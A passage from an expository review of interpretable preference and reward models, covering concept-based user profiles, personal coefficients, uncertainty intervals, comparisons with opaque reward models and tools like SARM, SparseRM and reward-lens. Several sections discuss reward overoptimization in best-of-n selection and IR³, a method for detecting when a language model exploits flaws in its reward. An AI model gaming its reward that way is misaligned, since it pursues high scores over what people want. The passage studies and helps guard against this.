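For participants who saw only the options, the researchers tested the concepts themselves by comparing a model that used the ten named concepts with one that used ten random directions in the embedding space. For everyone else, they compared the named concepts with and without corrections. Accuracy is the share of a person's 20 choices that a model predicted correctly, with each choice predicted from the other 19.

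| Comparison | Gain in accuracy, tuned settings | Gain in accuracy, live settings | Preference for the corrected profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: named concepts or random directions | +8.1 points | +7.3 points | – |
| Dilemmas: keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas: choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Movies: named concepts or random directions | +6.8 | +4.6 | – |
| Movies: keep or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
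| Movies: choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

(The last column averages answers on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favor the corrected profile.)

There are two accuracy columns because λ and μ had to be set during the sessions, and the researchers later concluded that these live settings gave the corrections too much weight. They picked new values by cross-validation, always testing on people whose data had not influenced the values. The accuracy with the new values is a fair estimate of what the method can do when tuned for a subject, but the profiles that participants saw came from the live settings.

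Named concepts predicted choices better than random directions with both settings, and at least about as well as principal components, so using readable concepts did not reduce accuracy here. Corrections helped on dilemmas, especially when the model had seen only a few choices. As it saw more choices, the models with and without corrections converged.

The keep-or-remove version may have done poorly on movies because the program derives each proposed level from the choice the person has just made. Keeping an inference therefore only repeats the model's interpretation of that choice. The person can add new information only by removing an inference, which indicates that the difference did not matter, but they can't indicate that the opposite is true.

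### When people prefer a profile that predicts no better

Participants preferred the corrected profiles by a wider margin on movies than on dilemmas, although the corrections to the movie profiles had not reliably improved accuracy. Low statistical power doesn't explain the lack of a reliable improvement. For the keep-or-remove group with tuned settings, the published figures imply a 95% interval for the change in accuracy of about −2.1 to +0.7 points, so any real gain was under a point.

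Familiarity is one possible explanation. People had just told the program what they liked, and the corrected profile included those statements. They might approve of any profile that did so, whether or not the statements were right. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who denied that the stockings' position had influenced their choice, would presumably have approved of a profile that left position out.

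The corrected profile may also have been better in a way the accuracy test couldn't show. Participants chose what to watch "right now", and a person who values emotional depth may still want a comedy on a weekday evening. Participants may also have chosen a movie for its lead actor or avoided one they had seen the week before, and none of the ten concepts covers these reasons. So the profile could be right about someone's general tastes and still fail to predict these 20 choices.

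The ratings of single predictions give the second explanation some support. Participants rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate than the uncorrected model's, including on movies. But each person rated only two predictions, usually about different pairs, and people may agree with a prediction they would not have made themselves.

A control group could help decide between the explanations. Some participants would get a profile with another person's corrections, or with the same number of random changes. If people liked these profiles almost as much as ones with their own corrections, their approval would be weak evidence of a profile's accuracy. Researchers could also ask people to choose again a month later, or to rate the movies after watching them, and check which profile better predicted their answers.

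For now, we should separate the claim that a profile predicts a person's choices from the claim that it describes what the person values. Developers can test the first claim on held-out choices. The person has some authority over the second but can also be wrong about it. A developer who reports only that users approve of their profiles has tested neither claim.

### When personal coefficients add nothing

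Eldagla and colleagues looked for personal preferences in real feedback and found none that improved predictions. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, starts from a reward model's embeddings of 4,096 numbers and learns a few shared directions in that space, usually eight. Each person has a weight for every direction, made up of a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

person's weights = shared weights + personal deviation

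A penalty keeps individual deviations from the group small, which acts as a prior centered on the group. To measure what the deviations contribute, the researchers set them all to zero and checked how much accuracy changed.

The deviations lowered held-out accuracy by 0.07 percentage points on 200 annotators from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 pairs each. That change is indistinguishable from zero, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.19 points. Removing the penalty made no difference, and neither did keeping only annotators with at least 250 pairs. Personal directions also gave no advantage on PRISM, where 1,029 participants supplied far fewer pairs each.

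The researchers then fitted the shared weights to 140 annotators and tried to adapt the model to 60 new ones. The shared weights alone correctly predicted 66.6% of the new annotators' choices. Adapting the model lowered this to 65.4% with five pairs per person and 66.1% with 50, because with so few pairs the individual deviations mostly fitted noise.

Eldagla and colleagues also tested their method on planted preferences, because a method that finds no preferences may be unable to detect them. They first created 60 artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. Averaged over four runs, a user's own fitted direction predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's did. In a second test, they used the real PRISM embeddings and gave two groups of users opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy was 83% with the planted preference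 and 54% without it. The method can therefore detect strong personal preferences from little data. It is less good at telling people apart, and matched only about half of the artificial users to their own tastes.

I think this result is compatible with that of Movva and colleagues, who found large differences between people in the same dataset, although the two seem to conflict at first.

Everyone shares the same learned directions, which may not include one that separates prose from lists. Movva and colleagues already knew which concept varied most, let only that coefficient vary between annotators, and matched the prior to its spread. Even then, AUC rose by only about 0.01. They also seem to have chosen the concept using data from some of the annotators they tested it on, which may slightly inflate the result.

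Eldagla and colleagues note that weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings represent differently, may still exist. Their result is still a reason to be cautious about personal profiles, because a program can always produce a different list of coefficients for each person, and the differences may be only noise. An easy way to check is to compare how well each person's profile and the group's profile predict that person's held-out choices.

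### Different weights or different readings

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) collected more data per coefficient for each reader. It had seven students compare 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. For each pair, they said which story was more authentic, empathetic, engaging, emotionally provocative and complex, and which they preferred overall. A separate logistic regression for each student predicted the overall preference from that student's five other answers.

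Judging by their coefficients, two readers relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave fairly high weight to several qualities. The study calls these groupings exploratory, which is appropriate for seven people with 60 choices each.

Pairs of readers preferred the same story overall in 51.9% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The study plausibly attributes this to readers weighting the five qualities differently, but readers also disagreed about the qualities themselves. Pairs agreed on which story was more complex only 52.1% of the time, and on which was more engaging 53.3% of the time. If readers differed only in their weights, they would agree about the qualities, so much of the disagreement must come from how each person reads the stories.

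Any profile that uses a language model's concept scores can misrepresent a reader, because those scores are the same for everyone. If a reader finds spare prose engaging but the model gives it a low score for engagement, the regression may give that reader a low coefficient for engagement even though they care about it a great deal. Using each reader's own ratings avoids this, but people who like a story may afterwards rate it highly on every good quality, and the coefficients would then partly measure how they justify a choice.

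### Intervals that admit ignorance

A profile with a single number per concept doesn't show how uncertain those numbers are after only 20 choices. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a posterior, the range of profiles that remain plausible given a prior and a person's choices. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, uses this estimate to build a personal model. They start with 16 to 29 copies of a language model, each trained to do well on one quality, such as coherence or imagery in stories. They then average the copies' parameters, using the person's estimated weights to set how much each copy counts.

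The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, and the prior treats all the qualities alike. This setup keeps the estimates stable, but it assumes that nobody dislikes any quality on the list.

To test the intervals, Shen and colleagues drew simulated people from the prior, generated their choices and checked how often a 90% interval contained the true coefficient. This share, called the interval's coverage, should be close to 90%.

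| Method | Coverage, 10 choices | Average width | Coverage, 25 choices | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Pairwise Merging | 88.9% | 0.176 | 89.2% | 0.191 |
| Prior alone, ignoring the choices | 89.8% | 0.171 | 89.9% | 0.171 |
| Coefficients without a prior, resampled | 53.1% | 11.1 | 61.6% | 9.0 |

The intervals after 25 choices (first row) cover the truth as often as intervals from the prior alone (second row) but are slightly wider, so the choices did not reduce the uncertainty about a typical coefficient at all. The intervals reflect our uncertainty accurately, but we still know very little about the person.

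The uncertainty intervals in a person's profile are reliable only if the prior is accurate. When the researchers fitted the model with a prior that assumed people were more alike than they were, the share of intervals containing the true weight fell to between 71% and 77%. Real people don't come from a known distribution, so nobody can rule out the same error in their profiles.

The choices did carry some information, which can shift the center of a posterior without changing its width. With 100 choices per person, the personal models beat an equal mixture of the copies in 92% of decided comparisons on summaries of radiology reports, 77% on image captions and 64% on stories. Language models playing people with particular tastes made nearly all these choices and judged the results. The only human test had a single annotator, one of the researchers, who played two roles.

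Coefficients fitted without a prior changed more from one sample of 100 choices to the next than those fitted with one. Yet the simulated people preferred the models built from them in 72% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 55% on captions and 57% on stories. The prior pulls the weights towards equality, which makes a profile more stable but less distinctive. Someone who wants to read a profile may reasonably choose a stronger prior than someone who wants to act on it.

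### Choosing more informative pairs

If people will make only 20 choices, we can try to pick better pairs. For a single concept, a pair contributes

information = P × (1 − P) × (difference in the concept)²

and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A pair whose outcome is already 95% certain contributes about a fifth as much as an even one with the same difference, because we learn little from an answer we could have predicted.

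When a profile includes several concepts, the pairs also have to make it possible to distinguish their effects. Suppose that formatting and length each differ by one unit in all 20 pairs, and the person is about equally likely to choose either text. If the more formatted text is also the longer one in 18 pairs, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.75. If it is the longer one in only 10, the standard error falls to 0.45. Reaching that precision with the first design would take nearly three times as many choices.

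Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, apply this idea to image generators. Their method creates options that maximize the total information about a person's coefficients. Here the formula for information becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair of concepts. P depends on the coefficients we are trying to learn, so they replace it with its average under a prior that favors no direction, which is one half for two options. The best pairs then depend only on the difference vectors, so a program can plan all the questions before the person answers any. The method needed fewer questions than random selection in tests with artificial preferences and with GPT-4.1 mini standing in for a person.

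Movva and colleagues found a similar benefit with real annotators. They estimated the personal coefficient for prose versus lists either from random conversations or from those whose answers differed most on that concept. The targeted conversations improved AUC more, especially when they used only a few. Only two or three of sixteen random pairs would be informative about this concept. Nearly all the targeted pairs are informative, but they are also the most extreme, and a person who dislikes an answer made up entirely of bullet points may not mind a short list.

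## Comparison with opaque reward models

A short list of named concepts limits what a preference model can learn. People may respond to something that isn't on the list, or combine the concepts in a way that a weighted sum can't represent. An opaque reward model has neither restriction, so we would expect it to predict choices better. Movva and colleagues found that it does, while Calderon and colleagues found no difference.

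### Predicting people's choices

Movva and colleagues trained an opaque reward model on each of five datasets, starting from Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model with about 3 billion parameters. They compared each one with two logistic regressions, one using the full embedding difference (1,536 numbers) and one using the 32 units of the sparse autoencoder, about four of which are active in a typical pair. The table shows the AUC of all three models. The last column gives the 32-unit regression's improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) as a share of the reward model's.

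| Dataset | Opaque reward model | Regression on embeddings | Regression on units | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

The reward model scores 0.094 higher than the units on average and 0.063 higher than the regression on full embeddings. So most of the gap comes from using a fixed embedding and a weighted sum rather than from reducing 1,536 numbers to 32. The units keep 84% of the improvement that the embeddings offer. The reward model can adapt its internal representation to the choices, and it reads each answer together with the prompt. A larger network made little difference; on Community Alignment, a model with 8 billion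 parameters predicted 68.7% of choices correctly, compared with 68.6% for the smaller one.

The gap varies so much between datasets that the average isn't very informative. On Arena, the units predict almost as well as the reward model, so a profile built from them covers most of what anyone can currently predict about visitors' votes. On HH-RLHF, they achieve less than a third of the possible improvement, so we should give a profile of its annotators less weight.

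Two choices in the study probably make the gap look smaller than it is. The regression included units without a valid name (10 of the 32 on Arena), and the data left out questions with a right answer, which would favor a network that can recognize the right answer.

Calderon and colleagues predicted about 66% of human choices with their concept scores, averaged over eight subject areas. The opaque alternatives did no better:

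| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Regression on concept scores | about 66% |
| Eight Gemini 1.5 Flash prompts, each with ten example choices, by majority vote | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked directly which answer is better | 64.0% |
| ModernBERT, a smaller network, fine-tuned on the same data | 61.2% |
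| Skywork, a ready-made reward model | 58.3% |
| QRM, a ready-made reward model | 57.7% |

Differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful with so few pairs. The conditions also favored the concept model. The 2,800 training pairs may be enough to fit a sparse regression but are very few for a network with billions of parameters. The concept scores also came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much more capable model than the Llama model used for comparison. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro itself is more informative. Asking that model about separate concepts and fitting weights to its scores predicted choices about two points better than asking it to choose directly.

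The two studies differ in the amount of data, the subjects and the measure of success, so neither shows how large the gap is in general. An opaque model should gain more from extra data, because a regression on a few dozen concepts soon reaches the point where more precise estimates barely improve its predictions. To measure this, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on increasingly large samples of the same dataset.

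### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers use a reward model both to predict choices between existing answers and to find or produce answers with high scores. These high-scoring answers may look quite different from anything in the training data. The simplest way to get them is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score.

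Selection also favors answers that the reward model mistakenly overrates. Suppose that one answer in 100 has a quirk that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else, such as a confident opening followed by nonsense. An answer picked at random has the quirk 1% of the time. If we keep the highest-scoring of 16 answers, we get the quirk 15% of the time, and with 256 answers, 92% of the time. The reward model's score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Reinforcement learning carries the same risk, since it also trains a language model to get high scores.

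Go and colleagues expected concept models to resist overoptimization better than opaque ones, because a model with 14 coefficients has less room to learn accidental patterns than a network with 3 billion parameters. They tested this in 2023 by having a small language model, Flan-T5-Large, write up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts. Their opaque reward model started from Flan-T5-XL, which also supplied one of their two sets of concept scores.

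The first test used two models of each kind, trained on separate sets of 10,000 pairs. One model selected answers, and its scores for them were compared with those of the other model of the same kind. As n grew, the opaque model's scores for its own selections rose further above the other opaque model's scores, which suggests that it was selecting for quirks of its training pairs. The two concept models' scores stayed much closer together, and were already consistent when each model was trained on little more than 500 pairs.

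This shows that a concept model depends less than an opaque reward model on which pairs we collect, but not that people would like the answers it selects. Both twin models used GPT-3.5 as the scorer, so if GPT-3.5 scores confident nonsense too highly, both will make the same error and still agree.

The second test addresses this by treating another reward model, trained on much more data, as the truth. Go and colleagues had this "gold" model label the pairs, trained the other models on those labels, and checked whether the gold model's score rose as they selected from more answers. The rank correlation between the gold model's score and a trained model's score is 1 if they always rise together.

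| Model used for selection | HH-RLHF | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts scored by GPT-3.5 (up to 16 answers) | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Concepts scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Opaque model | 0.665 | 0.057 |

On Stanford Human Preferences, using the opaque model to select from more answers did not consistently improve the results, as judged by the gold model. The figures in the first row come from an easier test, because selecting from 16 answers exploits a model's flaws less than selecting from 256. Scoring all 25,600 answers on 13 concepts would have taken 332,800 questions to GPT-3.5, which exceeded the researchers' computing budget.

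In the third test, each model picked the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared the pick with a random answer from the same 16. A model that picked at random would win half the time.

| Model used for selection | HH-RLHF | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 14 concepts scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 concepts scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Helpfulness alone, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 70.7% | – |
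| Opaque model trained on the same pairs | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Opaque model trained on much more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The concept models clearly beat the opaque model trained on the same HH-RLHF pairs, but most of the advantage seems to come from simply asking a language model for a judgment. A single question about helpfulness raised the win rate from 58.8% to 70.7%, and the other 13 concepts added only 3.5 points, about one standard error. An opaque model trained on more data did about as well as the concept models on HH-RLHF. On Stanford Human Preferences, the difference between the opaque model and the Flan-T5 concept model is well within the margin of error.

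The judge may also have favored the concept models. Go and colleagues told Claude to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, all of which are on their list of concepts, while the opaque model had learned from people's choices, which may depend on other things. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human evaluation. All the models are small or old by current standards, so the experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the benefit today.

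A concept model also lets us see what it is selecting for, whereas an opaque model shows only that the total score has gone up. As n increased on HH-RLHF, the scores for sufficient detail and attention to context rose more than the score for readability. Beyond a certain n, attention to context began to rise faster. An engineer who sees this can read the selected answers to check whether they take more account of the user's situation or only score as if they do.

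### Correcting the data behind an opaque model

Developers can also use a concept model to fix the training data of an opaque reward model. Movva and colleagues did this with data from Arena, whose visitors vote against refusals even when refusing is the right response. They trained a reward model on the original votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of four answers. The model had learned to avoid the safe answer, so it picked the best answer to 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

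They then ranked Arena's pairs by the refusal unit's activation, reversed the recorded choice in the top 1,000 pairs and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose to 46.2% on the safety questions and stayed within the original model's margin of error on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions.

Even so, 46.2% is a poor result. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight open reward models that score between 82% and 98% on the same questions. The experiment also doesn't show that an autoencoder is needed to find these pairs. In a separate check, Movva and colleagues had a language model search Arena for explicit refusals, and it found them in 8.8% of pairs. The autoencoder was useful because it drew attention to refusals before anyone had decided to look for them.

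Reversing a vote replaces the visitor's preference with the developer's judgment. Few people would object when the visitor chose instructions for a crime. But a unit's name can cover several things, so a developer who reverses 1,000 votes based on the name alone may reverse some reasonable ones. Reading a sample of the pairs first reduces this risk.

The relabeling also changes chatbot rankings. When the researchers recalculated Arena's ratings with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On this scale, a lead of 112 points means winning about 66% of battles.

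### Reward models with readable parts

Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by building a large network whose last step uses quantities that people can name. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and others published in 2024, predicts 19 separate ratings of an answer, such as helpfulness and verbosity. It learned them from several datasets, each of which has scores for only some of the qualities. Another part of the network reads the prompt and decides how much each rating should count:

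score = w₁(prompt) × rating 1 + … + w₁₉(prompt) × rating 19

ArmoRM gives each prompt its own list of weights, so it can reward brevity in reply to a quick question and detail in reply to a request for an essay, which a single set of coefficients can't do. But this also means it has no single preference profile. To describe what it rewards overall, we would have to average the weights over a set of prompts, and the result would depend on which prompts we chose.

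*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with ArmoRM. Some of its ratings have repeated definitions, the ratings are unevenly spread across the datasets, and nobody tested whether the model predicts each rating correctly. The underlying network had also learned from the same preference data beforehand. A number labeled "honesty" could therefore carry other information that helps predict choices.

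Their own model is a concept bottleneck, a network that has to predict named concepts first and can use only those to calculate the score. It has ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity and readability, and its weights also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o provides the training labels by judging which of two answers shows more of a concept. Labeling all ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so the program chooses which concept of which pair to ask about next. The best rule they tried picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

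information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a probability p, it is −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), which is 0.69 at 50% and falls to 0 at certainty. Suppose two versions of the model both fit the labels collected so far, but one gives a 90% chance that answer A is more readable and the other gives 10%. Their average is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69, while each version's own entropy is only 0.33. The difference, 0.36, is the expected information gain from a label, which would help show which version to trust. If both versions give 50%, the gain is zero. The two answers may be equally readable, and a label would not help choose between the versions.

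With this rule, the model learned the concepts faster than with randomly chosen labels, but it predicted preferences about equally well with either. A model's accuracy on preferences is therefore weak evidence that its concepts match their names. The main experiments compare ways of choosing labels and do not compare the bottleneck with an opaque model, so they do not show how much accuracy the bottleneck loses.

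Zhang and colleagues avoid concept labels by putting a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model. They call the result SARM and build it in two stages:

1. They run about 50 million text sequences through a Llama 3 model and train an autoencoder on its internal state halfway through the network, at the end of each sequence. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the autoencoder has 65,536 units, of which 192 are active at a time.
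2. They discard the second half of the network and calculate the score as a weighted sum of the active units. They then train the weights and the remaining layers on 80,000 preference pairs, with the autoencoder frozen.

The table compares the result with those of two other reward models on RewardBench 2. Skywork is the closest comparison because its developers also compiled the 80,000 pairs. The last row gives the result after Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size.

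| | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM (4.3 billion parameters) | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 | 73.6 |
| Skywork (7.5 billion) | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM (7.5 billion) | 65.7 | 41.9 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| SARM without the trained autoencoder | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 | 68.4 |

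SARM had the highest overall score in the comparison, ahead of even GPT-4.1, which scored 72.3. It beat Skywork by 1.8 points, 1.3 of them from the "ties" category, which covers questions with several equally good answers. The two models are nearly level on the other five categories. A readable last step evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy when a large network computes its inputs.

How readable that step is depends on the units, which GPT-4o named from texts that activate them. One unit, "calculations and programming", has a positive weight, and another, "harmful actions and advice", has a negative one. We can find out exactly how much each unit added to an answer's score, but 192 active units are too many to take in as a profile. Some names also fit badly. The texts that activate the unit for derogatory and offensive content include advice to live frugally, move often and use aliases,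 which sounds more like advice on avoiding capture than offensive content.

Developers can change SARM by editing a weight. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related unit by a constant, scores rose for the good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers. Getting the same effect in an ordinary reward model would require new training data, as in the Arena experiment.

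*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small network on top. It counts how often each unit of an existing autoencoder is active in chosen and rejected answers, then keeps the 128 units most associated with chosen answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. For a new answer, it measures how far the language model's internal state points in the direction of each of these 256 units, and the small network turns the measurements into a score. The table shows accuracy on two safety datasets and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

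| Input to the small network | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The selected directions are almost as accurate as the full state. But random directions come within three points, so the high accuracy mostly doesn't come from what the directions mean. The score isn't a weighted sum of the 256 numbers, because the small network has a hidden layer of 512 units. We can see which directions Liu and colleagues selected, but there is no coefficient for how much each one counts.

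Their results give some later support to the idea that restricted models are harder to exploit. They had a language model generate new pairs of answers, used a reward model to filter out bad pairs, and trained the language model on the rest. Filtering with the selected directions gave better final results than filtering with the full state on all three datasets (79.9% against 78.7%, 60.4% against 59.5%, and 65.2% against 64.9%), even though the full state was slightly more accurate on the original pairs. These margins are small, and filtering optimizes less strongly against a reward model than picking the best of 256 answers does.

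### Inspecting a finished opaque model

We can also try to take an opaque reward model apart rather than build a readable one. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for this purpose. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which is a list of numbers, and the reward model's score is a weighted sum of the final list. The library can therefore split the score exactly into one contribution from each component. A model with 32 layers has two components per layer and an initial embedding, so there are 65 contributions plus a constant.

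These contributions add up to the score, but they don't show how the score would change if a component's output changed, because later layers use that output and may compensate. To measure this effect, the library swaps a component's output between the preferred and the rejected answer, reruns the rest of the network and records how much the score changes.

Nadaf applied both methods to Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs for each. The average correlation between ranking components by contribution and ranking them by effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Looking only at contributions would therefore have revealed almost nothing about which components mattered, and might have been misleading.

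An interpretable preference model doesn't have this problem, because each concept affects the model's score only through its own coefficient.

Components such as "the second part of layer 20" also mean nothing to a reader, so the library can split the score by the units of a sparse autoencoder instead. The sum is then only approximate, because an autoencoder never rebuilds its input perfectly. It may rebuild most of the internal state and still miss the small part that determines the score. *IR³* (2026), a method for detecting when a language model exploits flaws in its reward, therefore adds a penalty during training for errors that would change the score. It describes the resulting breakdown as a scorecard that an auditor can search for suspicious features behind high scores.

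### What named concepts leave out

A weighted sum can't represent a concept whose effect depends on another. Suppose that people like confidence in a correct answer and dislike it in a wrong one:

| | Hesitant | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −2 |

Suppose people like confidence in correct answers and dislike it equally in incorrect ones. If half the answers are correct, the coefficient for confidence comes out near zero, although confidence matters in every case. A network that can recognize correct answers could learn this pattern. A regression could too if we added the product of confidence and correctness, but 32 concepts have 496 such products, and more than two concepts may interact. In experiments by Wedgwood and colleagues, networks that also read the prompt predicted AI judges' choices far better than weighted sums did, so some of what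 these sums miss may be such interactions.

Concepts learned from a network's internal states can appear to measure correctness when they actually respond to something simpler. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on high-reward reasoning. Its features separated good solutions from bad ones, but most of the separation reflected whether the solution was finished. Text length, whether the reasoning section had ended and whether there was a boxed final answer were enough to reach an AUC of 0.70. A classifier that saw only the text did as well as the features. Someone who had named one of these features "sound reasoning" would have been wrong, and a high coefficient would have made the mistake look like a finding about what people value.

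Opaque models can take the same shortcuts, and we are less likely to notice. They also don't reliably recognize correct answers. Skywork found the best of four answers to only 60.1% of the mathematics questions on RewardBench 2. The better remedy may be to ask a strong language model whether each answer is correct and use its verdict as a concept score. Language models have become much better at mathematics since Go and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this in 2023. The coefficient for correctness would be easy to read, but each score would come from a network as opaque as any reward model.

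This approach is also slow. An opaque reward model processes an answer once, while a language model that scores 13 concepts has to answer 13 questions about it. Calderon and colleagues reduce the number of questions by skipping concepts that don't apply to the prompt or have a coefficient of zero. For a developer scoring millions of answers during training, the difference in speed could still determine which kind of model to use.

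An opaque model can help find concepts that nobody has named if we train it on the same pairs as the concept model and look at where their predictions differ. When the concept model predicts an even choice and the opaque model confidently predicts the correct one, people are probably responding to something that isn't on the concept model's list. Reading those pairs side by side may show what it is.
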